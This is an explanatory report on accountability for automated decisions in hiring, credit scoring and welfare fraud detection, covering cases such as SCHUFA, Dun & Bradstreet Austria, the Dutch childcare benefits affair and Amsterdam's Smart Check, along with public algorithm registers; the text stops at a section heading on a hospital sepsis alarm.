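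Workday may well be right about many of the 15,000, because the features did not score applicants if the employer never switched them on. But to belong to the group, a person has to show that the software "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them, and Workday and its customers hold the evidence in their records. A notice like the one New York requires would have told applicants at the start whether they had a reason to ask.

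A second lawsuit, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which regulates companies that compile reports on people for lenders, landlords and employers. An employer must get an applicant's permission before obtaining such a report, and must give her a copy before rejecting her because of it. She can dispute mistakes with the company that compiled it. The plaintiffs, who sued in January 2026, argue that Eightfold's scores of job applicants are such reports and that applicants never received these protections. Eightfold has said that it uses data from candidates and its customers and does not scrape social media.

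The outcome may depend on whether Eightfold gathers and evaluates information about people for employers, as a credit bureau does, or only supplies a tool that employers use on their own applicants' data. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) described the credit-bureau theory as still being tested in October. If the plaintiffs win, applicants could see what an employer had received about them without having to prove bias. They could also correct errors that an impact ratio would not reveal, such as a wrong job title or a missing degree.

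Private lawsuits matter more when public enforcement is weak. Mills also reports that a federal memo in June 2026 argued against enforcing the law on disparate impact, which covers practices that look neutral but harm one group more than others. The impact ratio measures this kind of harm. But lawsuits are slow and expensive, courts often keep companies' documents confidential, and a settlement can end a case before the public learns how the software worked.

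### Europe's postponed rules

The EU's AI Act treats recruitment software as high-risk. Developers will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, document the system and design it so that people can supervise it. Employers will have to tell candidates when such software helps make decisions about them. These duties were to begin on 2 August 2026, but National Law Review reports that an amendment published nine days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027.

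The official reason for the delay is that the technical standards are not ready. According to Data Protection Report (2026), the extra time lets Europe's standards committee publish them, so that developers know how to comply. The European Commission proposed the change in November 2025 as part of a larger package, which more than a hundred civil society groups and unions attacked as a rollback of digital rights.

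The missing standards are a fair reason to delay the rules on data quality and risk management, which are hard to follow without more detail, but not the notice to candidates, since an employer does not need a technical standard to write "we use software to rank applications". The delay also gives developers 16 more months to sell systems that may stay outside the rules for years, because software already on the market when the rules begin has to comply only if its developer later makes significant changes to its design. Even when software is covered, the Act generally lets developers of recruitment systems assess their own compliance, whereas New York requires an independent auditor.

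## A refused phone contract and the right to an explanation

While the AI Act's high-risk rules are on hold, an older European law lets people ask why software decided against them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. An Austrian woman relied on it after a phone company refused her a contract costing €10 a month. She won in 2019, but more than five years later judges were still deciding what the company that had scored her must tell her.

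### When a score counts as a decision

The right to an explanation applies only to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Credit agencies used to tell anyone who invoked it that they only calculate scores and the lender decides.

A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German agency with records on 67.9 million people. SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its method in broad terms, but said that the factors and their weights were trade secrets.

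The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected SCHUFA's argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* in December 2023. It relied on a German court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low, and held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would owe OQ an explanation, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the bank generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

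Workday makes a similar argument in California, saying that it is a vendor and made none of the decisions. The SCHUFA judgment makes that argument much harder to make in Europe, but the meaning of "strongly" is still open to dispute. A lender could claim that the score was only one of several factors, much as employers in New York can say that software does not "substantially assist" their hiring.

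### The €10 contract

The Austrian woman, known as CK, was refused the contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, then called Bisnode, rated her a poor credit risk. She complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy exempted it from telling her more.

Dun & Bradstreet had told CK little, and what it did tell her was confusing. It said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and it gave her a score that showed very good credit, but the phone company had apparently received a profile that showed the opposite. In October 2019 a federal court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already done enough, although it had given CK no new information since the ruling.

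CK sued again, and a Vienna court appointed an expert to say what information she needed. The expert listed her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to disclose other people's scores so that CK could compare them with hers and check that it was telling the truth. Richard de la Tour (2024), the CJEU's adviser on the case, puts the number of people at 25 or more in his opinion, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Disclosing their scores would have exposed strangers' finances to CK, so the Vienna court asked the CJEU how much the GDPR required.

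### What the company must explain

On 27 February 2025, the CJEU found in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that there is "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of its result. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, briefly and in plain language, so that she can understand which of her data it used. It must do this even if the model is complicated. The judges reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it.

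The judges did not adopt the expert's list. A complex formula, or a description of every step of the calculation, would not satisfy the duty to explain, because few people could follow it. They suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far the result would have changed with different personal data. CK has a separate right to see and correct her data, and she can ask for the profile the phone company received. If that profile differs from the one she saw, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain the difference.

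A company that claims a trade secret must now show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's and decides how much she may see. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow Austria's rule, which normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. Judges and officials now make the decision instead of the company, but they may need their own experts. In March 2025 Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers about the judgment.

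In *Explaining credit scores*, Langenbucher and Bauer (2025) doubt that withholding the formula helps consumers, since a specialist could have read it for them. The judges treated the applicant as having to understand the explanation alone. CK's case is a good argument for outside help, since the first explanation she received appears to have been wrong.

### Explaining a simple scorecard

Lenders have long used scorecards, which give points for each fact about an applicant and approve anyone who reaches a cut-off. This invented one has three inputs and a cut-off of 70 points:

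| Input | Points |
|---|---|
| Monthly income | 10 below €1,500, 25 from €1,500 to €2,499, 40 from €2,500 |
| Time at current address | 5 under two years, 15 from two to under five years, 25 from five years |
| Missed payments in the past two years | 50 for none, 20 for one, 0 for two or more |

A woman who earns €2,300 a month, moved a year ago and has missed one payment gets 25 + 5 + 20 = 50 points, so the lender refuses her.

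The lender could explain this with a list of reasons, ordered by how many points each input cost her. But "cost" implies a comparison with somebody. The lender might compare her with people who just passed or with all applicants:

| Input | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 25 | 34 | 9 | 27 | 2 |
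| Address | 5 | 11 | 6 | 16 | 11 |
| Missed payments | 20 | 32 | 12 | 38 | 18 |

The missed payment ranks first in both comparisons. Her income ranks second in one and last in the other, although the scorecard is the same.

The lender could instead give a *counterfactual explanation*, which is the smallest change to her data that would have altered the result. If $x$ is her data, $f$ the score, $t$ the cut-off and $d$ some measure of the distance between two sets of data, the explanation is the $x'$ that solves

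$$\min_{x'} d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \ge t$$

Several changes would get her over the line:

- With no missed payment, she would have 80 points.
- After five years at the same address, she would have 70.
- With €200 more a month and another year at her address, she would have 75.

The choice of $d$ determines which change counts as smallest. The first two alter only one input each, but she cannot undo a missed payment, and she would have to wait four more years to reach five at her address. A pay rise and one more year might be easier. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) describes a pilot survey in which people chose between two such changes for a rejected loan applicant. The standard distance measures predicted their preferences poorly, and some people picked one option only because the other required an implausibly large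 change.

Even a well-chosen counterfactual tells her only what needs to change. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) distinguishes it from *recourse*, advice on how to make the change, which requires knowing what causes what. If she changes jobs to earn €200 more, for example, she may have to move house, which would reset the second input.

Huang and Grote (2026) emphasise in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that contesting the refusal is a different aim again. If the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name, the explanation "with no missed payment, you would have been approved" would alert the applicant to the mistake at once. "With €200 more a month and another year at your address, you would have been approved" is equally true, but she could set about meeting those conditions and never discover the mistake.

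The lender chooses which of these to send. Langenbucher and Bauer warn that a scoring company can pick the counterfactuals that make its decisions look best, and that nobody without access to the model could easily tell. They propose a neutral intermediary, probably a public body, to examine the model and produce explanations in a standard form. A cheaper safeguard would be to send all applicants the data used to score them along with the explanation. In this example, the applicant would then see the false record of a missed payment, whichever counterfactual the lender chose.

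### Why complex models are harder to explain

A scorecard adds up its points, so each input has a fixed effect. In a more complex model, the effect of one input can depend on the others. Suppose a model takes 30 points off anyone who has both moved recently and missed a payment, but none off someone who has done only one of these. Removing either fact would restore all 30 points, so one could fairly blame the move, the missed payment or both.

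*Shapley values*, an idea from game theory, are a popular way to divide a score among the inputs that produced it. The program adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each changes the score. Here it would attribute 15 points to each fact. With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations to try, so programs usually estimate the answer from a sample. Their designers also have to choose what replaces an input that is left out. They might set a missing income to zero, the average, or another applicant's income, and each choice can give a different list of reasons.

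*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods for explaining a model's individual results. The methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, in what order, and even whether an input had counted for or against the person. They disagreed more on a set of 1,000 German credit applications with 20 inputs than on criminal records with seven. Of 25 data scientists interviewed, 21 had run into such disagreements at work. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal under one method and against it under another. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, people either settled the disagreement by a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to settle it.

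Some disagreement between the methods is harmless, because they measure slightly different things. But a company that can choose among six legitimate methods can pick whichever one gives the result it prefers.

A counterfactual explanation of a complex model can also be correct but useless to the person who receives it. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account whose bank tells her she would get a loan if she had $14,000. She saves $5,000 a year and applies again at 34, assuming that being two years older won't matter and that having more money could only help. Both assumptions are true of a sensible scorecard, but a complex model may approve her at $14,000 and refuse her at $15,000, or refuse anyone who is 34. She could not have known this from the bank's explanation.

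Günther and colleagues propose adding a card that states how far the advice holds. They built one for a simple model trained on old German loan data. Its advice to an applicant is to put 100 marks into a savings account, with a note that this stops working if she opens a checking account. The card also lists a new job and another dependant as changes that might affect the result. It makes the advice safer to follow and also exposes a rule that a bank might be embarrassed to defend.

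### SCHUFA's new score

A lender can also avoid the problem by using a simpler model, as Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions. SCHUFA's new score moves in that direction. PwC Legal explains that it uses 12 published criteria, while the old method used about 250 pieces of data. People can add up their own points. For example, someone with no record of payment problems gets 264 of a possible 999 points for that alone, while someone who has just settled a debt gets 100.

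SCHUFA's announcement of the new score also weakened its case for keeping the old one secret. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that judges saw no plausible reason for SCHUFA to refuse a detailed explanation when it had already promised full transparency in future.

Some people are still dissatisfied after the points were published. The federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv, 2026) collected complaints from people whose rating had dropped from "excellent" to "good" or lower although their finances had not changed. Part of the reason must be that the old and new scores use different scales and criteria, so an old score of 98.5% does not become 985 points. The complaints are not a representative sample, but they suggest that people want to know why a rule treats them as it does, as well as what the rule is.

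A bigger problem is that the lender may be using another score. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, only about 25% of the companies that used its older industry scores had switched to the new score, and SCHUFA expected about half of all customers to be using it by the end of 2026. Until the rest switch, someone can calculate her new score correctly and still not know the score behind her refusal.

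### Whether explanations help

The best-known experiments on this question had discouraging results. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some people could see the model's formula, which was a simple sum.

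People who saw a formula with two inputs were better at guessing the model's predictions, but they did not follow its good predictions any more closely than people who saw a black box with eight inputs. The researchers also included an odd apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see that figure on the screen corrected the error less than those who could not.

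Later experiments in the series suggest why. When the researchers pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the difference almost disappeared. People also corrected the model better when they had made their own estimate before seeing it. The formula seems to have distracted them from the apartment. This complicates the case for readable models, because people who can see a rule may not notice where it fails. But a specialist searching the formula for mistakes would be doing a different job from people paid a few dollars to price a dozen apartments, so the finding doesn't defeat that case.

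Newer studies have found similar problems among professionals. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested eight versions of Shapley-value explanations on 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, in 3,735 case reviews. The explanations made participants more confident, but no version made their decisions more accurate. Most of the researchers work for Feedzai, which sells fraud detection software, so they had little to gain from this result.

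Explanations in fluent prose may do no better. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by language models led people to rely on a program's predictions more often. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, so average accuracy did not improve. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) also finds little evidence in earlier studies that explanations improve decisions.

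*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports a loan experiment in which counterfactual explanations appeared to reduce people's understanding of what was on the screen, though a few participants found them helpful.

These results should worry a bank that counts on its staff to catch the model's mistakes, but they are much weaker evidence about CK's case. Nearly all the participants were using a model to judge something or somebody else, while she wanted to challenge a judgement about herself and knew facts about her own life that no analyst had. A better test of the right to an explanation would give people refusals based on their own records, with errors planted in some of the records. One group would get a list of reasons, another a counterfactual and another the raw data, and the researchers would count how many people in each group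 found the error.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for decades, whether a person or a program makes the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must state its specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It can't just say that she failed to reach the required score. If the lender used a credit bureau's score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose that score and name the bureau, so that she can check her file for errors.

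The reasons can be very short. The official commentary on Regulation B says that giving more than four is unlikely to help, and lets a lender write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. It also accepts either of the comparisons in the scorecard example, with applicants who just passed or with all applicants. The woman refused in that example would learn that a missed payment counted against her, but not that she was 20 points short or what would have earned her those points. Still, she would get this without going to court, while CK spent years in litigation.

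Colorado's 2024 AI act went well beyond credit. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and deployers to assess their systems' effects. Governor Jared Polis signed it but worried that it would burden companies and that it regulated results regardless of intent. Legislators postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026 with SB 26-189, which sets narrower duties to give notices and explanations and creates a limited right to human review, starting in January 2027.

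There is a reasonable case for the change. A small company can send a notice and state its reasons, but may not know how to prove that it took reasonable care against every form of discrimination. A person who has been refused can also use that information herself, without waiting for a regulator to act.

The case against a right to an explanation is that each person gets an explanation only after the decision, and individual explanations cannot show the differences between groups that New York's auditors measure. The 2024 act would have given companies a reason to look for those differences. Human review helps only if reviewers notice mistakes. The apartment experiments suggest that reviewers should judge the application themselves before they see the program's result.

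### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission package that proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk rules would also amend the GDPR. The proposed amendments would keep the wording on "meaningful information about the logic involved" and clarify that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. Companies could then automate more decisions with confidence, but they would still have to explain them.

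Another proposed change could narrow the right in practice by letting companies refuse an access request if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting her data. That might stop people from flooding companies with requests in the hope of a settlement. But someone who has been refused credit may want an explanation in order to sue, and a company could call that abuse too. She would then have to argue about her motives before she could find out why she was refused.

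## Welfare fraud scoring in the Netherlands and public registers of algorithms

Dutch parents who asked the tax authority why it had stopped their childcare benefits often got no explanation. From 2013 the authority used a risk model to choose which families to investigate, and the officials who investigated them could not see why the model had selected a family. The government resigned over the affair in 2021. Hoping to avoid a repeat, Amsterdam tested a welfare model whose workings people could read. Governments in the Netherlands and Canada now list many of their algorithms in public registers.

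### How the tax authority scored parents

The Dutch state pays part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study, from a third for high-income families to as much as 96% for low-income families. It pays in advance and calculates the exact amount afterwards, so a family may have to pay some of it back.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains how the model scored applications for this money. Its developers compared correct and incorrect past applications and used several dozen risk factors. An application got one or more points for each factor whose criteria it met, and the points added up to a risk score. The software approved applications with low scores automatically and sent those with the highest scores to an official, who did not learn what had raised the scores.

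One factor was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without Dutch citizenship got higher scores. The government told Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not mean using nationality as a risk factor. That claim is hard to defend because the model scored Dutch citizens differently from everyone else, even though it did not distinguish between other nationalities, such as Ghanaian and German.

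The model also adjusted itself as new results came in, which can make a suspicion look confirmed. Suppose 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 foreign applicants both make mistakes in 10% of their applications. If officials check 100 of the Dutch applications and 300 of the foreign ones, they will find about 10 mistakes in the first group and 30 in the second. A model that treats unchecked applications as correct would then estimate that foreigners make three times as many mistakes, and would select even more of their applications for checks.

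### What the model did and what people did

When the model selected a family, the authority stopped the family's payments at once. Officials then asked the parents for more evidence but often would not say what was missing. The authority could reclaim everything it had paid, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature on the childcare contract or a late payment of the parents' own share. If parents it had labelled as fraudsters owed more than €3,000, it assumed intent or gross negligence without checking and refused to let them repay in instalments. Poorer families owed more because they had received more. Some lost their homes, and some marriages broke up under the strain.

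The model selected families for officials to review, but it did not determine the repayment rules. The government had been adopting harsher policies against benefit fraud since 2011, two years before the model came into use. The tax authority also had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to reclaim money even when an accusation was wrong. Some of the discrimination did not involve the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians, officials searched their database and investigated all 6,047 applicants of Ghanaian nationality.

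If the authority had picked families at random, it would have ruined fewer foreign families and more Dutch ones, but a missing signature would have cost each family just as much. Under milder rules, the same biased model would still have discriminated against foreign parents by subjecting them to unfair delays and paperwork, but it wouldn't have bankrupted anyone. Amnesty International calls the model a "small but important" aspect of the affair.

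The affair came to light slowly. In 2016 and 2017, four advisory bodies warned that the benefits system could quickly put people in serious financial trouble. In August 2017, the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, reported on the harsh treatment of 232 families. Neither the advisory bodies nor the Ombudsman needed to see inside the model to recognise the problem. The public began to pay attention in 2018. The Dutch Data Protection Authority described the use of nationality in July 2020, and that December a parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. By that June, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims, and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 in compensation.

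### The judgment against SyRI

A year before the cabinet fell, a court had stopped another Dutch fraud-detection system, SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*). It let public bodies combine their records on people's work, taxes, fines, property and housing, and produced "risk reports" naming people worth investigating. According to The Hague District Court (2020), officials had linked records for an earlier version in an environment known as "the black box". SyRI and its precursors mostly searched particular neighbourhoods, as in 19 of the 21 completed projects begun between 2008 and 2014. Nobody notified the people named in risk reports, so they had to suspect that a report existed before they could ask about it.

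Civil rights groups, a trade union and two individuals challenged SyRI in court. On 5 February 2020 the court held that the law behind it violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim, but said that a state introducing new technology has a special responsibility to balance the technology's benefits against people's privacy. The law failed to strike that balance because the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". According to the University of Antwerp's summary of the case, the law gave benefit recipients too little insight into the risk indicators and how the model worked.

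According to ESCR-Net, a network of human rights groups, the court held that the state had not proved SyRI to be transparent and verifiable, and that a risk report has a significant effect on the person it concerns. The state's secrecy therefore counted against it, and the court did not have to find that SyRI had accused the wrong people. In New York, by contrast, if an employer publishes no audit of its hiring software, outsiders cannot prove anything.

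The judgment did not change the government's reasons for wanting such systems. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* argues that challenging algorithms one at a time leaves in place a political climate in which poor people and immigrants are treated as suspects. Critics soon campaigned against a proposed successor that they called "Super-SyRI". The childcare affair supports the argument, since much of the harm came from rules and attitudes that would have remained even if the model had been removed. But the court case gave people a way to stop a system without first knowing how it worked.

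### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam began designing a welfare model called Smart Check in 2019. Caseworkers then screened every application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit an applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted the model to take over the screening, so that investigators would trouble fewer people and find more errors.

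The newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw published an investigation of the project in June 2025. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) contains the full story, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the tests behind it.

Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, including their assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", which learns how much each input should add to the score, so that officials can see which inputs raised an applicant's score. Anyone who scored above 0.56 would go to the investigators.

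The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so it could learn the investigators' habits along with the applicants' mistakes. When the city tested it on recent applications in 2022, it was biased even though it had never seen anyone's nationality. Lighthouse Reports shows how the size and even the direction of the bias depend on the question:

| What share of... | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
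|---|---|---|
| all applicants did the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| all applicants did it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| applicants who did not need investigating did it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| the people it flagged did not need investigating? | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but a flag was more likely to be a mistake if the applicant was Dutch. The figures imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones deserved investigation, at least in the investigators' judgement. With such a difference, no model that ever flags people wrongly can make all four measures equal. If it wrongly flagged the same share of all applicants in both groups, blameless non-Dutch applicants would be more likely to be flagged than blameless Dutch ones, because they make up a smaller share of their group.

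The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread wrongful investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with non-Western nationalities as those with Western ones. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few public bodies do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

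To reduce the gap between nationalities, the developers changed the weight of past cases in training. Among cases that deserved investigation, they gave less weight to those of people with a non-Western nationality and more to those of people with a Western one. They did the reverse for cases that did not deserve investigation. The gap nearly disappeared on the city's chosen measure but grew on the last measure in the table. The model also became less fair to full-time parents, a group the change was not designed to protect.

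### The objections and the pilot

The city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others, did not. City staff presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and, in response to its comments, used fewer inputs and left out age. In March 2022 the council asked the city to stop altogether, writing that the algorithm was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, thought there was "too much emotion" in the group. Bias tests could not settle the council's objection, which was to scoring every applicant to find so few fraudsters.

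Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that a model can treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain districts. He also asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied.

Between June and August 2023 the city ran Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

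The model probably flagged too many people because its cut-off of 0.56 was too low. More than half the training cases had been worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal harder to explain. Some of it may have been chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, the 22% difference would mean about 146 wrongly flagged women and 120 men. A model that treated both sexes alike would produce a gap at least that large in about 8% of such pilots. The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain, because the two published accounts disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot.

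De Koning wanted about a year of further testing, but admitted that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a biased algorithm. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Screening went back to the caseworkers, whose decisions the city had also found to be biased. The city promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than humans. One good reason is that a model applies the same mistake to everyone, while caseworkers' mistakes vary, but this doesn't excuse leaving the caseworkers' bias uncorrected.

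Amsterdam let journalists check its work. Privacy law prevented the city from handing over applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the journalists received only totals. *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first of its kind that Lighthouse Reports knows of. It requires some trust in the city, which could have invented the numbers, and staff could not exactly reproduce some of their earlier results. But the totals broadly matched the city's internal reports and were unflattering to the city. Rotterdam, by comparison, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested its own welfare model for bias against vulnerable groups.

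The researcher Hilde Weerts says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can only really establish discrimination once it has happened. Smart Check, for example, passed the city's test on nationality and then failed in use. NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) reports that a Dutch commission called in May 2026 for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

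### What a public register records

In spring 2023 Amsterdam listed Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, a website where Dutch public bodies describe the algorithms they use or are developing. The register is meant for citizens, their advocates, journalists and supervisors, and one of its stated goals is "increasing trust in government".

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examined what such an entry tells people, using the register of an unnamed Dutch municipality, which listed 18 algorithms in use and two retired ones. The entry chosen was for Avola, a program that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare. Avola follows rules that people wrote from the law, so it is not a machine-learning black box. The researchers interviewed municipal staff and held workshops in which staff, ombudsmen and civil society groups annotated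 a map of the system and marked what was missing. Only eight people took part, none as a benefit claimant, but they were experts who might use a register on claimants' behalf.

The entry listed Avola's data sources, the laws it applied, the caseworker's role and the ways to complain. It recorded only "Yes" for whether the municipality had assessed the effects on privacy and on fundamental rights. Participants could not tell who had done the assessments, when, or what they had found. They also could not tell how the municipality handled complaints in practice. One ombudsman said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power".

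The researchers obtained the fundamental rights assessment. The answer to a question on the form about how the municipality measured Avola's errors was that errors happened but were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. Someone should then have counted the errors, because nobody can know they are marginal without a number.

### Canada's register and its visa system

Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries, counting what the entries disclosed and classifying their descriptions of the algorithm, the organisation and human judgement. Each entry has fields for the system's purpose, main users, developer, data sources, results and stage of development. About 86% of the systems are for government employees. Only 21% use personal information, but the entries for another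 24% don't specify the data used.

The entries contain a lot about efficiency but little about how staff learn to use a system, when they may overrule it or how often it is wrong. A border agency tool that flags high-risk travellers and goods draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system listed, yet its entry includes almost nothing about how officers treat a flag. The researchers used a good deal of judgement in their sorting and did not calculate how consistently different people would have done it. Their complaint about missing information is easier to verify because anyone can read the entries.

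Some systems may be missing from the register. Only 42 of more than 200 federal organisations are in it, though the others may have no AI to report. Chinook, a tool that summarises visa applications for officers, is not listed under that name. Immigration lawyers have worried that officers rely on its summaries instead of reading the full file. The immigration department says Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel and is not AI. Even if that is right, an applicant might care more about whether an officer read her file than about whether the software counts as AI.

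The same department also has a model that sorts visitor visa applications by complexity and approves the eligibility of some simple ones, but can't refuse any. Canada requires an impact assessment for such systems, and the department has published the one for this model with a review by the National Research Council, a government research body. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared these documents with about 3,200 posts from Reddit forums on Canadian immigration.

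The published documents are reassuring but give limited detail. The reviewers praised the model, a decision tree, for its transparency. They also suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the decision tree. The assessment rates the effect on people's rights as "little to no impact". Only nine of its 65 questions about risk ask for a written explanation, and many of the supporting documents, such as those on bias testing, are not public.

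Applicants on Reddit tried to work out the rules from one another's results. One described a friend who was refused a transit visa for a layover of about four hours, partly for having too little money, after reporting having C$1,500. "Is this not enough?" the poster asked. Others discussed waiting times that had risen from about 210 days to more than 390. A pregnant woman worried that her parents would not get visas before the birth.

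These posts can't show what the model did. Only about 5% of them concerned visitor visas, and people who were refused or waited a long time are probably more likely to post. Because an officer makes every refusal, the traveller would need an explanation of that particular refusal, rather than the whole decision tree, to learn why C$1,500 was too little. The complaint about waiting is more relevant to the model's task, since speeding up simple cases may do little for complicated ones, but staffing and the number of applications also affect the queue. Das and colleagues are right that an assessment can overlook how a year's delay affects a family if it treats a reversible decision as a minor harm.

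### Whether registers discipline officials

Defenders of registers can reply that an entry does some good even if no claimant reads it. De Troya and colleagues cite Nieuwenhuizen, who found that registers can have a "disciplinary effect" on public bodies and called filling in a register a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". To complete an entry, officials have to find out which algorithms they have, consider the risks and check that someone has dealt with them. This benefit is plausible, especially in an organisation that has never made such a list.

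The Avola entry shows how weak this discipline can be, because officials could truthfully write "Yes" beside an assessment that contained no error rate. Amsterdam had tested for bias before it registered Smart Check, and the pilot's measurements, not the register, exposed the later problems. Better evidence that registers impose this discipline would be a list of systems that officials corrected or withdrew because they could not complete an entry honestly.

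Critics often object that ordinary people cannot understand registers, and Rotterdam's Court of Auditors could not tell whom that city's register was meant to inform. This matters less if ombudsmen and journalists can use the entries on the public's behalf. But the experts in de Troya and colleagues' workshops could not get what they needed either, so simpler language would not be enough. The entries would have to include the assessments themselves, with the date and software version.

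A register that required figures would serve both purposes. It could require officials to report how many people a system flagged in the past year, how many of those flags were wrong, how the errors differed between groups, and how many people complained successfully. Officials would then have to measure these things, and an ombudsman could compare their figures with the complaints she had received. Someone independent would still need to check the entries, since a government that did not regard "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" as the use of nationality might have left nationality off the form. For benefits systems, the entry should also state what happens to people after they are flagged, including whether payments stop and how much the authority can reclaim.

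## A hospital sepsis alarm tested by outsiders

Many register entries leave out how often a system is wrong. Hundreds of American hospitals also lacked that figure when they started using a program that warns of sepsis. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan measured the program's error rate and found that it did much worse than its maker had reported. The maker has since released a better version. Since 2025, a federal rule has required companies to describe such tools to hospitals, but the government will drop the requirement at the end of 2026.

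### What the alarm does

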